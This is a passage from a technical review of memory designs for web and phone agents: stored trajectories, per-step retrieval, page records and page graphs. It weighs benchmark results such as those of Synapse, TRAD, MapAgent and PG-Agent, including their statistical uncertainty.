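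The prompt contains several past trajectories, followed by the new task and everything that has happened in it so far. The model writes the next action, or several at once if it doesn't need to see a new page in between. Writing several at once reduces the number of calls to the model and the opportunities for error.

The third part is retrieval. Synapse selects

arg top-n_{d ∈ D} sim(q, d)

where D is the memory, q is the embedding of the new task's description, d is the embedding of a stored one, and n is the number of records to retrieve. Despite its name, sim is the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between the two embeddings,

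‖q − d‖ = √((q₁ − d₁)² + (q₂ − d₂)² + …)

so the agent takes the n records with the smallest values. If every embedding has length 1, then ‖q − d‖² = 2 − 2 cos(q, d), and distance puts the records in the same order as cosine similarity.

For Mind2Web, the embedding encodes the website's name, its domain (such as shopping) and the task description. For the short tasks of MiniWoB++, it encodes the task description and the first page. There the agent takes the three nearest records, finds the most common task type among them, and uses all the exemplars for that type.

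### A worked prompt

In one MiniWoB++ task, the agent has to delete a file with a given extension using a simulated terminal, a window for typed commands. The command "ls" lists the files and "rm" removes one. The prompt contains three complete runs. The table shows one of them, shortened, followed by the new task.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Stored task | Delete a file ending in .png |
| Observation | An empty terminal |
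| Action | Type "ls", press Enter |
| Observation | alloy.png, script.zip, shark.html, sudo.gpg |
| Action | (Note: *.xxx is not allowed here.) Type "rm alloy.png", press Enter |
| New task | Delete a file ending in .gpg |
| Observation | An empty terminal |
| Action by the model | Type "ls", press Enter |
| Observation | index.rb, media.html, window.gpg |
| Action by the model | (Same note.) Type "rm window.gpg", press Enter |

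The stored run shows the model how to write an action and to list the files before deleting one. The note about *.xxx describes this particular terminal. In an ordinary terminal, "rm *.png" deletes every file with that extension, so general knowledge would have misled the model. The model repeated the note and replaced the old file name with the new one in the last step.

A plain recording of someone's keystrokes would not include that note. The flight-booking exemplars have similar comments, such as that airport codes need brackets and that the calendar opens on 31 December 2016. Synapse's prompts therefore supply much of the knowledge the model lacks through these comments.

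### Synapse's results

On MiniWoB++, Synapse succeeded 99.2% of the time across 64 tasks, using demonstrations from only 48 of them. It averaged almost 100% on the other 16. An earlier agent, RCI, averaged 90.6% on 54 tasks and needed separate examples for each one.

These 16 tasks were not very new, though. For example, the memory had no exemplars for "click-checkboxes" or "login-user", but it had some for "click-checkboxes-large" and "login-user-popup". Shortening the pages also helped the agent. In the flight task, the program that reads the results finds the price of the cheapest or shortest flight, so the agent only has to press the button with that price. The result shows that well-prepared exemplars can nearly solve simple interfaces, but it is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones.

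Mind2Web is more informative. The memory contained 1,009 runs from 73 websites, and each of the three test sets differed more from it than the last. Zheng and colleagues added the parts of Synapse one at a time, and the agent used the same exemplars for every task until they added the last part. The table gives step success rates with GPT-3.5.

| Test set | MindAct | Shorter pages | + whole runs | + retrieval | Gain from retrieval | Mean distance |
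|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, known websites | 17.4% | 25.2% | 29.2% | 30.6% | 1.4 | 17.0 |
| New websites, known domains | 16.2% | 19.6% | 22.7% | 24.2% | 1.5 | 24.3 |
| New domains | 18.6% | 24.3% | 26.2% | 26.4% | 0.2 | 32.9 |

Synapse scored an average of 9.7 points more than MindAct across the three sets. Shorter pages contributed 5.6 points, whole runs 3.0, and retrieval only about one. The comparison is therefore much stronger evidence for the prompt design than for the memory.

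The last column is the average distance between a new task and the records retrieved for it. Retrieval helped a little on new tasks and new websites, and hardly at all in new domains, where the records were furthest away. With CodeLlama-7B, a smaller model, the gains were 1.9, 1.0 and −0.2 points. *TRAD* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2024) reports slightly different figures for Synapse, which give gains of 1.7, 1.3 and −0.6 points. These differences are small, and the test sets differ in more than distance, but in all the results retrieval adds almost nothing in new domains. Zheng and colleagues suggest that exemplars from unrelated domains may have influenced the model there.

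When a model doesn't know an application, a stored run from that application can supply the missing knowledge. If the memory has no such run, the agent can at best use runs from similar applications. For example, a run on one airline's website may show that dates are entered before searching, but not where another airline has put its date field.

Even with retrieval, Synapse completed very few whole tasks. With GPT-3.5 it completed 2.4% of new tasks on known websites, 0.6% on new websites and 1.5% in new domains. With CodeLlama the best figure was 3.2%. Such low completion rates are almost inevitable when step success is low. If each step independently had a 30% chance of success, a five-step task would succeed about once in 400 attempts (0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024). Mind2Web also penalises valid alternative routes, so the true figures may be somewhat better, but raising step success by one percentage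 point will not make such an agent reliable.

### Retrieving once per task or at every step

Synapse searches its memory once, before the first action, and shows the model the same runs throughout the task. Zhou and colleagues see several problems with this. Tasks with similar descriptions can need quite different actions. Long runs may not fit into the prompt. Most steps of a retrieved run are also irrelevant to the current decision, but the model may copy them anyway.

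One test task was to find good sources of potassium for toddlers on a health website. Synapse retrieved runs that matched the word "search", including one about buying organic dog food, and then clicked the wrong element instead of opening the site's section on toddlers. A more useful example would have been a step from a shopping site where someone opened the baby section, even though that person was shopping for something else.

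Their system, TRAD, looks for such steps. It first retrieves whole runs, as Synapse does, but only to help the model write a "thought", a short statement of what to do next. It then compares the embedding of this thought with those of the thoughts attached to every stored step, and takes the closest steps from different runs. People wrote the thoughts for a small number of stored steps, and an LLM wrote the rest, given the correct action for each step.

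TRAD also adds the steps just before or after each retrieved step, labelled with their position. Without these neighbours, step success on Mind2Web fell from 28.0% to 24.5%, below the 26.4% that Synapse scored without retrieval. The thought used for retrieval is written before the answer is known, so it can be wrong, and a single step retrieved with a wrong thought is a poor guide. TRAD did best with two later steps and no earlier ones.

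| Step success on Mind2Web (GPT-3.5) | New tasks | New websites | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapse without retrieval | 28.9% | 22.1% | 26.5% |
| Synapse, one search per task | 30.6% | 23.4% | 25.9% |
| TRAD, a search at every step | 30.8% | 24.0% | 28.0% |

Searching at every step made almost no difference on known websites but gained two points in new domains. This makes sense because a whole task from another domain is rarely relevant, while single steps such as opening a menu or typing a city recur across domains. TRAD still completed only 2.1% of whole tasks. In the household text game ALFWorld, where all the agents ran on GPT-4, it completed 96.8% of the 134 tasks, about four more than a version of Synapse that also wrote out its reasoning (93.8%).

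The gains were larger when the memory included runs from the websites being tested. An insurance company used TRAD for office work such as filling in inquiry forms, with 100 recorded runs for each of four websites. On 20 new tasks per website, TRAD raised the share of completed tasks from 65.0% to 92.5%. On the form-filling site, an agent that saw random steps completed 50%, one that saw random steps from relevant runs completed 45%, and TRAD completed 80%. The first two results differ by one task out of 20, so they are effectively equal. On this site, finding relevant runs helped little unless the agent also found the relevant steps.

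Retrieving steps instead of whole runs also reduces processing. Gupta and colleagues found that each additional whole run added around 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) to the processing for one task, because the model rereads the prompt at every step. They also tried short snippets, selected by the agent's latest thought, placed at the end of the prompt and removed after one step. The snippets improved performance with almost no extra processing. The best arrangement combined a whole run, to show the course of the task, with snippets for the current step.

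### Human demonstrations on a phone

*LearnAct* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a few human demonstrations help a phone agent. A model turns each recorded action into a sentence, so that a click at certain coordinates becomes "On Search Page, click the search box, to enter keywords". It also records information that a later step may need, such as a price. The agent retrieves demonstrations once per task, by cosine similarity between their instructions and the new task's instruction.

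The recorded test has 251 tasks in nine apps, averaging about 14 steps each. For each task, the researchers chose one to three of the most similar tasks in the same app as demonstrations. The table gives the share of steps on which the model chose the right action with the right target or text.

| Model | No demonstration | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.3% | 51.7% | 55.6% | 57.7% |
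| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 77.5% | 82.8% | 81.9% | 82.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71.8% | 77.3% | 78.5% | 79.4% |

Most of the benefit came from the first demonstration, and more examples could lower scores. In the messaging app Signal, UI-TARS scored 92.6% without a demonstration, 89.3% with one and 84.4% with three. The two smaller models had also trained on 2,001 other tasks from the same dataset, so their results reflect training as well as in-context learning.

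Much of Gemini's large improvement may have little to do with knowledge of the apps. Without a demonstration, it already chose the right kind of action, such as a click or a swipe, about two-thirds of the time, and its errors were mostly in the target or the text. Randomly chosen demonstrations raised its score from 19.3% to 41.6%, about two-thirds of the full gain, and retrieval added the other ten points. A demonstration also helped almost as much when its screens and actions were less similar to the new task (29.3 points) as when both were highly similar (35.6 points), although every demonstration came from the same app as its task. Perhaps Gemini mainly needed to see the required format for screen positions, which almost any demonstration would show.

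The descriptions mattered about as much as the choice of demonstration. With the right demonstrations but no sentences explaining the actions, Gemini scored 40.6%. This is consistent with the effect of the notes in Synapse's prompts. Coordinates from an old screen are little help on a new one, but "click the search box" still applies.

Liu and colleagues then ran the two smaller models on 101 live tasks from AndroidWorld. They left out Gemini, which had better step accuracy but had completed few tasks in preliminary trials. Adding one retrieved demonstration raised UI-TARS's completion rate from 18.1% to 32.8% and Qwen's from 9.9% to 21.1%. These gains are large, but people had recorded the demonstrations for the same 101 tasks. Unless the search excluded them, the closest match was a run of the task itself, perhaps with different names or dates. The result is good evidence that memory helps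 when it covers the user's task, but much weaker evidence that it helps when it covers only the app.

*UI-Mate* reports that a newer model also benefits: one demonstration raised its 27-billion-parameter agent's average score on 30 OSWorld tasks from 40.3% to 65.8%. The agent scored 77.0% on the whole benchmark, so these tasks were unusually hard for it and left more room for improvement. On 33 longer office tasks, strict success rose from 17.2% to 35.4%. UI-Mate converts the recording into a workflow of subtasks that the agent can adapt to the current screen, rather than showing the agent the raw recording.

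## Page records that guide planning

MapAgent, the phone agent that Kong and colleagues published in July 2025, saves a separate record for each page visited during a run. It gives the model the relevant records during planning, before the agent acts on the phone. The idea is that a user's next task will probably differ from earlier ones but will often involve the same pages.

### From one run to several page records

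Each page record has a description of what the page is for, a list of its main controls, the action path that leads to it and a label. In the notation for trajectories, if a run starts on the app's first page and shows some page in observation o_i, the path to that page is everything the agent did before it:

path_i = (a_0, a_1, …, a_{i−1})

Every step that opens a new page therefore produces another record. The messaging app WeChat is a convenient example. WeChat's *How to Set Dark Mode* gives the route to that setting as Me > Settings > General > Dark Mode. A run that followed it would leave at least these four records (the later tasks are invented):

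| Page | Action path | Later task it could help with |
|---|---|---|
| Me | Me | Change the profile picture |
| Settings | Me > Settings | Change the notifications |
| General | Me > Settings > General | Change the language |
| Dark Mode | Me > Settings > General > Dark Mode | Go back to light mode |

An agent that stores whole runs, like Synapse, would file this run under its original task, "turn on dark mode". A request to change the language might not retrieve it, because the two requests have little in common. MapAgent compares the new request with the stored pages, so the record of the General page can match even though the original task didn't involve the language. AutoDroid had already done something similar for single controls, using random clicks.

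Splitting the run into page records loses some information. The record of the General page omits the screens along the way and what the agent did after it arrived. The path may include detours and details specific to the old task, such as the name of the person whose chat the agent opened. The path also starts from the app's first page, but the app may open on a different page if the user left it there.

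A path also doesn't specify what the agent should do once it reaches the page. WeChat's Dark Mode page, for example, has an "Automatic" option that makes the app follow the phone's own setting. Whether the agent should turn it on depends on the request and on how the phone is currently set. The planner can at least learn from the list of controls that the option exists.

MapAgent's separate collection for each app keeps WeChat's Dark Mode page apart from the very similar page in the phone's own Settings app.

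### Planning in two rounds

MapAgent first plans without its memory. The model divides the user's task T into subtasks, using only what it already knows, and assigns each one to an app:

T → (T_1, app_1), …, (T_n, app_n)

For each subtask, the agent then searches the collection of the assigned app and takes the three closest pages:

R_i = top-3_{m ∈ M(app_i)} cos(q_i, v_m)

Here M(app_i) is the collection, q_i is the embedding of the subtask and v_m is the embedding of record m. The cosine is the same measure of closeness as before. Finally, the model receives the subtask with the three records and writes a more detailed version of it:

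T_fg = LLM(T_i, R_i)

"fg" stands for fine-grained, and the first plan is the coarse one. The formulas simplify the procedure, but they show why two rounds are needed. The agent can't choose a collection until it has identified the app it needs. A request that involves two apps would also make a poor query, since its embedding would mix the two and might not be close to any single page.

The drawback is that the second round depends on the first. If the coarse plan assigns a subtask to the wrong app, the agent searches the wrong collection and is unlikely to notice the mistake from the records it finds there.

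Kong and colleagues illustrate the method with a task involving dark mode in both the phone's Settings app and WeChat. The coarse plan handled the Settings part correctly but, understandably, got the WeChat part wrong. Someone who knows phones in general would expect a dark mode somewhere in an app's settings, but might not know that WeChat's settings are under "Me", or that the option is one page further down, under "General".

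The agent then assigned one subtask to Settings and the other to WeChat, searched each app's collection, and gave the pages it found to the planner. The new plan corrected the error and spelled out the path to the page, so the executor only had to recognise the next button on each screen instead of finding the page itself.

In this example the right page was in the memory. When it is not, a plain top-three search still returns three pages, which may mislead the planner. *DeltaReplay*, which presents a later agent, tested this with a memory that held only weakly related tasks from the same app. Adding the retrieved records to the prompt lowered success from 39.6% to 25.0%. Those records were steps of runs rather than page summaries, so the size of the loss may differ for MapAgent, but keeping a separate collection for each app does not rule out the problem.

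### The executor and its Judge

Two copies of the multimodal model GPT-4o carry out the detailed plan. The Decision-maker chooses the actions, and the Judge checks after each action whether it worked.

The Decision-maker sees the screen with numbered marks on its controls, written õ_t, and produces a short piece of reasoning Θ_t along with each action. After the action, the Judge compares the screens before and after it:

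(E, P, A⁺)_t = JU(T_fg, o_{t−1}, o_t, Θ_{t−1}, P_{t−1})

E is its verdict on the last action, P is a summary of the progress so far, and A⁺ is a suggestion for what to do next. All three are ordinary sentences. The Decision-maker reads them before it acts again:

(Θ_t, a_t) = DM(T_fg, õ_t, (E, P, A⁺)_t)

Separately from the page records, the agent keeps short-term notes during the task, such as a price it must compare with another shop's.

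The retrieved records R_i appear in neither formula and influence the executor only through the plan, T_fg. This keeps the prompts short, because the model does not have to reread three page records at every step, whereas in Synapse it rereads whole runs. But if the plan contains an outdated path, the executor has no other record to consult. The Judge may well detect that a tap has not opened the expected page, but the two models then have to work out the correct path themselves, much as they would without memory.

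### What memory added on SPA-Bench

Kong and colleagues tested MapAgent on a Xiaomi 14 phone with SPA-Bench, a set of 340 live phone tasks. The set has 150 single-app tasks and 20 cross-app tasks in each of two languages, English and Chinese. On the single-app tasks, they ran the full agent, a version without the page memory, and a version without the page memory or the Judge.

| Version | Success, English | Success, Chinese | Seconds per step (English, Chinese) | Cost per step (English, Chinese) |
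|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, no Judge | 42.8% | 32.0% | 8.6, 9.8 | $0.021, $0.023 |
| Judge only | 53.1% | 43.3% | 14.1, 15.1 | $0.038, $0.039 |
| Judge and memory | 62.7% | 55.3% | 14.6, 15.9 | $0.040, $0.041 |

Memory raised success by 9.6 percentage points in English and 12.0 in Chinese. The Judge had contributed about as much, 10.3 and 11.3 points, but it added more than five seconds to each step and nearly doubled the cost, whereas memory added less than a second and about a fifth of a cent. (The published table's headings for time and money seem to be swapped, since the paper's text gives an average of 15.3 seconds per step, which fits the numbers in the column headed as cost.) The Judge is slower and more expensive because it needs a call to the model after every action, while memory needs only a search and one more round of planning before the first action.

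These are costs per step. A good path could save enough steps to make the agent with memory cheaper per task than the agent without it, while a bad path would add steps and raise the cost per task.

Kong and colleagues also report the Chinese results by difficulty. The scores for the three levels average exactly to the overall scores, so each level presumably has 50 tasks.

| Chinese tasks | No memory, no Judge | Judge only | Judge and memory | Extra tasks solved with memory |
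|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | 64% | 68% | 76% | 4 |
| Level 2 | 24% | 40% | 56% | 8 |
| Level 3 (hardest) | 8% | 22% | 34% | 6 |

EchoTrail-GUI's memory of whole runs helped mostly with easy tasks, while MapAgent's gain was larger on the two harder levels. This makes sense if the harder tasks lead to pages further from the app's first page, but the differences amount to only a few tasks.

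The version without memory seems to lack the second round of planning as well as the page records, since Kong and colleagues count that round as part of the overhead of using memory. This makes it hard to credit the whole gain to the records, because a model that gets a second look at its plan may improve it even if it learns nothing new about the app. The comparison lacks a control that plans twice without records.

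The other is that two of the English success rates don't match any whole number of successes out of 150 tasks. The closest possible rates to 53.1% are 52.7% (79 successes) and 53.3% (80 successes), and the 42.8% for the barest version doesn't fit either. Both figures fit 145 tasks (77 and 62 successes), while the full agent's 62.7% fits 150 (94 successes) but not 145. Perhaps a few tasks could not run in the reduced versions, or the figures are averages of some kind. Five missing tasks could change the English gain by at most about three points, so this is not a serious problem, but the Chinese figures are cleaner.

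### Comparison with other agents

The same benchmark includes results for M3A, an agent released with AndroidWorld that lacks MapAgent's page memory. With GPT-4o, M3A completed 64.0% of the English single-app tasks, two tasks more than MapAgent with its memory. On the Chinese ones, M3A completed 44.7% and MapAgent 55.3%.

MapAgent and M3A had the same success rate in English, but this doesn't show that memory is useless, because the two agents differ in many other ways. Without its memory, MapAgent was 11 points behind M3A, so memory made up for a weaker agent. Still, somebody choosing an agent for English apps in 2025 could have had the same success rate with M3A, without collecting any trajectories. A more important question for the value of memory is whether M3A would also have gained from the page records, since an agent that already explores well may have less use for recorded paths.

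On multi-app tasks, MapAgent completed 35% in each language, compared with M3A's 20% in English and 10% in Chinese. There were only 20 tasks per language, so MapAgent completed seven in each, while M3A completed four in English and two in Chinese. Kong and colleagues mainly credit the coarse plan, which splits one long task into several short ones, and the notes the agent carries from one app to the next. Neither of these needs page records. The ablation covers only single-app tasks, so the WeChat example is the only direct evidence that stored pages helped on tasks that involve several apps.

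A second set of 60 tasks, from an agent called CHOP, gave similar results. MapAgent completed 80.0% of the English tasks and 70.0% of the Chinese ones, while CHOP completed 70.0% and 63.3%. Each language had 30 tasks, so MapAgent completed three more tasks than CHOP in English and two more in Chinese.

### How uncertain the gains are

A benchmark is only a sample of tasks, so another 150 tasks of the same kind would have given somewhat different scores, and a second attempt at the same tasks might have too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to calculate this uncertainty for language models using standard methods from other sciences. Most results in this field still don't report it, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations.

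If we treat the runs with and without memory as two independent samples of n tasks, with success rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times this. For English,

SE = √( 0.531 × 0.469/150 + 0.627 × 0.373/150 ) ≈ 0.057

so the margin is about 11 points. It is also about 11 points for Chinese.

| Single-app tasks | Gain from memory | 95% interval |
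|---|---|---|
| English | 9.6 | −1.5 to 20.7 |
| Chinese | 12.0 | 0.8 to 23.2 |
| Average of the two | 10.8 | 2.9 to 18.7 |

By this calculation, the English gain could be due to chance, and the Chinese gain is only just large enough to rule chance out. The average of the two gains is stronger evidence, and it is reasonable to conclude that MapAgent's memory and second round of planning together helped, though how much is very uncertain. We also can't tell whether they helped more in Chinese apps than in English ones, because the two gains differ by 2.4 points, with a margin of error of about 16 points. The margins of error for the three difficulty levels are 17 to 19 points each, larger than any of the gains.

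These margins are probably too wide, however, since both versions attempted the same tasks. Some tasks are easy for any agent and some are hopeless, and neither kind tells us anything about memory. Miller therefore recommends comparing the versions task by task. Let b be the number of tasks that the agent solved only with memory, and c the number it solved only without. The gain is (b − c)/n, and when n is large its standard error is approximately

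SE_paired = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

On the Chinese tasks, memory raised the number solved from 65 to 83. This gain of 18 equals b − c, where b is the number of tasks solved only with memory and c is the number solved only without it. The margin of error depends on the individual values of b and c, which can't be calculated from the published totals.

| Solved only with memory (b) | Solved only without (c) | 95% margin on the 12-point gain |
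|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 5.2 points |
| 28 | 10 | 7.8 points |
| 38 | 20 | 9.8 points |
| 47 | 29 | 11.2 points |

The last row is roughly what we would expect if success with memory were independent of success without it, so it gives the same margin as the first calculation. Two versions of one agent should agree more often than that. By the same arithmetic, the gain for English would be distinguishable from chance as long as memory made the agent fail no more than about 20 tasks that it could otherwise solve.

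A paired test therefore needs the result of every task under both versions. The numbers b and c are also useful on their own, because memories with the same net gain can differ in how many tasks they break. A memory that wins 18 tasks and loses none is a safe addition to an agent. One that wins 47 and loses 29 has the same net gain but often misleads the agent, and the higher average doesn't help a user whose familiar tasks stop working.

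The test should also account for which app each task comes from. If the memory has good records for one app and poor ones for another, the first app's tasks will tend to improve together, so they are not independent evidence. Miller handles this by treating related questions as a cluster, which tripled the standard error in one reading test. SPA-Bench's tasks come from a few dozen apps, so clustering could widen the margin of error again, perhaps enough to cancel the gain from pairing.

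Repeating each task would remove some of the remaining noise. In one of Miller's examples, where the chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a second attempt at each question reduces the variance of a score by a third, and four attempts halve it. But more attempts can't make up for too few tasks. An unpaired comparison would need nearly 400 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of ten points. A paired one would need about 190 if memory changed the result of a quarter of them. SPA-Bench has 300 single-app tasks, 150 in each of two languages.

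### Is an action path a few-shot example?

Kong and colleagues attribute the gains at all three levels to the list of controls and the action path. They argue that the list makes up for what the model does not know about the app, and that the path "also serves as an exemplar", so retrieving it amounts to few-shot learning. They cite Brown and colleagues' work on GPT-3 and Min and colleagues' experiments with wrong labels.

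A path is a summary, though, rather than a demonstration. "Me > Settings > General > Dark Mode" includes no task or screens, unlike Synapse's exemplars. The same line appears in WeChat's instructions for users, which few people would call a few-shot example, so it seems more natural to say that the planner looked up a fact.

Kong and colleagues' description still has some merit. The planner has to write steps, and a path consists of steps, so a path resembles the answer half of an example. Three paths in the prompt might show the planner how detailed its own plan should be. Even if GPT-4o has learned that a setting exists, it may still write "turn on dark mode in WeChat" as a single step. Spelling out the steps may help in itself, as Shi and colleagues' comparison of o3's plans with human ones suggested.

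The reference to Min and colleagues fits less well. If action paths worked like the labels in their experiments, a path to the wrong page would be nearly as useful as a path to the right one, as long as the format was the same. That seems very unlikely in the WeChat task, where the first plan failed because the model lacked the correct route. A path to the wrong page would not have supplied it.

The ablation doesn't show what caused the gain, because removing the memory takes away the description, the controls, the path and the second round of planning all at once. To separate their effects, a researcher would have to change only what the record contains.

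*Learning How to Remember* (2026) uses this kind of design to test whether an agent does better with a stored screen as text or as an image. All the methods it compares use the same bank of records and the same model with fixed weights. One version gets the old instruction, a text description of the screen, and the action. The other gets the screenshot instead of the description, with everything else unchanged, so any difference in the results must come from the form of the record.

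For MapAgent, the researcher would save one coarse plan for each task and the three pages retrieved for each subtask, and reuse them in every version. Otherwise a change to the records might also change their embeddings, and the agent would retrieve different pages. The second round of planning would then run with five different inputs:

| Version | What the planner sees in the second round |
|---|---|
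| A | The coarse plan only |
| B | The plan, with page descriptions and controls |
| C | The plan, with action paths |
| D | The plan, with descriptions, controls and paths |
| E | As D, but each path leads to some other page of the same app |

Comparing A with the existing agent without memory would show the value of planning twice. Comparing D with B would show the value of the path, and comparing C with A would show its value when it has to work alone. Version E tests the few-shot claim. If E does nearly as well as D, the planner mainly needed to see what a path looks like. If E does no better than B, the planner needed the specific path. I can't predict the result with confidence, but the WeChat example and the results with corrupted or unrelated records both suggest that the planner needs the specific path.

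The separation would not be perfect, because B contains some of the information in C. A list of controls on the General page includes "Dark Mode", which is the last step of the path. Adding a version in which the planner sees a complete run to the same page would also test whether a real demonstration works better than its summary.

None of this would be expensive. If a task takes ten steps on average, five versions of 300 tasks come to 15,000 steps. At MapAgent's reported rates, they would cost about $600 and take about 63 hours on one phone.

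### The remaining failures

Kong and colleagues sorted the tasks that MapAgent failed in SPA-Bench by their main cause.

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Poor recognition of the interface | 36% |
| Misunderstanding the task or its context | 25% |
| Errors in the XML output | 15% |
| Leaving out a step | 12% |
| Other | 12% |

The most common failure is misreading the screen. A path can include the step of tapping "General", but it doesn't show where the button is or whether a switch is already on. Output errors, where the model writes its answer in a form that the program can't process, also have nothing to do with knowledge of the app. These two causes account for about half of the failures, and better page records would prevent few of them. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and models have since become much better at operating screens, so a current model with the same memory would probably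 have fewer of these failures.

Omitted steps are the failure an action path should most obviously prevent, yet they still make up 12% of the failures with memory in place. Either the memory had no suitable page, the planner did not copy the full path, or the executor skipped part of the plan. Each cause would need a different remedy, but the failure categories don't distinguish between them. There is also no category for plans that went wrong because of a retrieved page. Such a failure could be counted under "misunderstanding" or "other", where it would look like the model's own mistake.

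## Linking pages into a graph

Separate runs and flat page records both leave out how an app's pages connect. Suppose an agent has saved two runs from a shopping app (both invented):

- "When will my parcel arrive?": Home > Orders > Order details > Tracking
- "Return these shoes": Delivery notification > Order details > Return form

Now the user asks for a return while the app is showing its home page. Neither run goes from the home page to the return form, and the only recorded path to the form starts at a notification that the user may have dismissed. But both runs pass through Order details, so the agent could follow the first run to that page and the second run from there: Home > Orders > Order details > Return form.

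A program can find such routes if it stores the runs as one graph,

G = (V, E)

In this example, the set of nodes V contains the six pages, and the set of edges E contains the five recorded moves from one page to the next, each stored with the actions that caused it. The Order details page has two ways in and two ways out, which makes four routes, although the agent has seen only two. If k runs with different beginnings and endings share one page, they form k² routes, of which k² − k are new. Ten such runs would give 90 new routes.

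A new route may not work when the agent tries it, because the graph treats all visits to a page as interchangeable and they aren't always. For example, the parcel in the first run was still on its way, and the app may show a return button only for orders that have arrived. What a button does can also depend on the account, the contents of the basket or an earlier choice.

### Subtasks that several tasks share

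*MobileGPT* (Lee, Wasi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early memory of this kind. Each app has its own graph, with pages as nodes and subtasks, such as "search for a contact", as edges. The edge for that subtask stores the taps and typing it requires, with a blank for the contact's name. An agent that learned to search for Bob when sending him a message can reuse the subtask to search for John when reading messages from him.

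On 185 tasks in 18 apps, MobileGPT completed 82.7% at the first attempt, compared with 74.7% for AutoDroid and 67.4% for AppAgent. When it repeated the tasks from memory, it completed 82.2%, one task fewer. Memory therefore did not make MobileGPT more reliable in this test, but it did save time and money. On 80 tasks repeated with new details, such as a different recipient, MobileGPT took 62.5% less time and cost 68.8% less than an agent with the same prompts and no memory. It completed 79 of those 80 tasks, but only after a person had corrected its mistakes from the first round.

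Lee and colleagues also measured how often subtasks recur. While the agent was learning the first set of tasks, the share of actions it could take from memory averaged about 28% over eight apps. The share was 50.1% in Telegram, because many of the tasks involved finding a contact, but only 6.7% in Gmail, so the potential gain from joining tasks depends heavily on the app.

### How PG-Agent builds and searches its graph

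Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PG-Agent*, start from runs that people have already recorded. They describe each run as a path sampled from the app's underlying graph, and try to recover the graph from many such paths. A multimodal model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, goes through every run one action at a time:

1. It describes the action in a sentence, since coordinates mean nothing without the screenshot.
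2. It compares the screens before and after, and decides whether the action opened a new page. If not, as with typing into a field, the description joins a queue and the program moves on to the next action.
3. If the page did change, the model summarises the new page. A search finds the stored pages with the most similar summaries, the model picks the closest, and then it compares the two screenshots. If they show the same page, the program reuses the existing node. Otherwise it creates one.
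4. The program adds an edge from the old page to the new one. The edge holds the queued actions and the task that the person was doing.

On AITW, the set of recorded phone tasks, 231 runs with 1,983 screenshots became 700 nodes and 940 edges. Each of AITW's five task categories has its own graph, so a single graph can cover several apps.

At each step of a new task, PG-Agent summarises the current screen and finds the four most similar nodes. From each edge leaving those nodes, it runs a breadth-first search, which visits the nearest pages first, for up to three steps and collects the tasks stored on the edges it passes. This produces a list of guidelines, each pairing the actions on one outgoing edge with the tasks they can lead to.

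In the shopping example, an agent on the home page would find that tapping Orders can lead to tracking a parcel or returning an item. This tells the agent the next action and where it can lead, but not the whole route. On AITW, the agent gets up to 20 guidelines per step. The search starts from the screen and doesn't use the user's request, so the model has to pick out the relevant guidelines.

### Memory and the multi-agent design

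PG-Agent also divides its work among four copies of the model. The first splits the task into subtasks, the second describes the screen, the third plans the current subtask and the fourth chooses the action. The third and fourth receive the guidelines. Chen and colleagues also ran the whole system without the guidelines, so their effect can be separated from that of dividing the work. The table gives the share of steps predicted correctly.

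| Test | Model alone | Several agents, no guidelines | Several agents with guidelines | Gain from guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AITW | 48.1% | 58.3% | 59.5% | 1.2 |
| Mind2Web, new tasks | 26.2% | 50.2% | 52.9% | 2.7 |
| Mind2Web, new websites | 27.9% | 47.6% | 48.7% | 1.1 |
| Mind2Web, new domains | 25.0% | 50.4% | 53.3% | 2.9 |

The ablation shows that the division of labour accounts for roughly nine-tenths or more of the improvement, which is 11 points on AITW and more than 20 on Mind2Web. Without the ablation, a reader could easily have credited the whole improvement to the graph.

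The small gain from memory may not come from knowing where things are, either. If the guidelines had shown the agent where things were, it should have picked the right control more often. But on Mind2Web, the share of steps on which it did so changed by only 0.1, −0.3 and 0.8 points on the three test sets. The agent improved at choosing what to do with the control. Its score for typing rose by 18 to 25 points, while its score for clicking fell slightly, a drop that Chen and colleagues attribute to inconsistent labels in the dataset.

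This would also explain why the largest gain came in new domains. The graphs contained no pages from those domains, so they couldn't supply routes, but a habit such as typing into a search field is useful on almost any website. The result seems to be better evidence that the text on the edges works as a set of examples than that page graphs are general, which is what Chen and colleagues take it to prove.

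The Mind2Web graphs were also poorly connected, with 416 nodes but only 365 edges. Each edge can join at most two pieces of a graph, so these graphs must have consisted of at least 51 separate pieces. That is unsurprising for 252 runs spread over many websites, but it leaves few shared pages where runs can be combined. The AITW graphs had more edges than nodes, which gave the method a better chance of combining runs.

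Adding more runs didn't consistently help. The AITW graphs used a tenth of the training runs, and using all of them lowered scores in four of the five categories. On Mind2Web, the changes were −0.3, 1.3 and 0.7 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that a few runs are enough, which is encouraging if runs are hard to collect. But the same result would also appear if the contents of the graph mattered little on these tests. Both benchmarks score agents against recorded human runs, so an agent that finds a new route by combining two runs gets credit only if a person took the same route.

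### What other systems store

Other systems differ in what they treat as a node, what they attach to an edge, and when they search.

*GUI-explorer* (Xie, Shao and colleagues, 2025) stores what single actions do, without linking them into routes. Its agent explores an app using goals that a model derives from the screen and the app's own list of functions. It discards actions that changed nothing and, for the rest, saves a picture of the control with a sentence such as "Clicking this button opens search history". During a task, the agent looks up every control on the screen, and a model ranks the results by how useful they are for the request. This helps the agent interpret ambiguous icons but not find a button several pages away. Each step takes about 66 seconds, including more than 28 for ranking.

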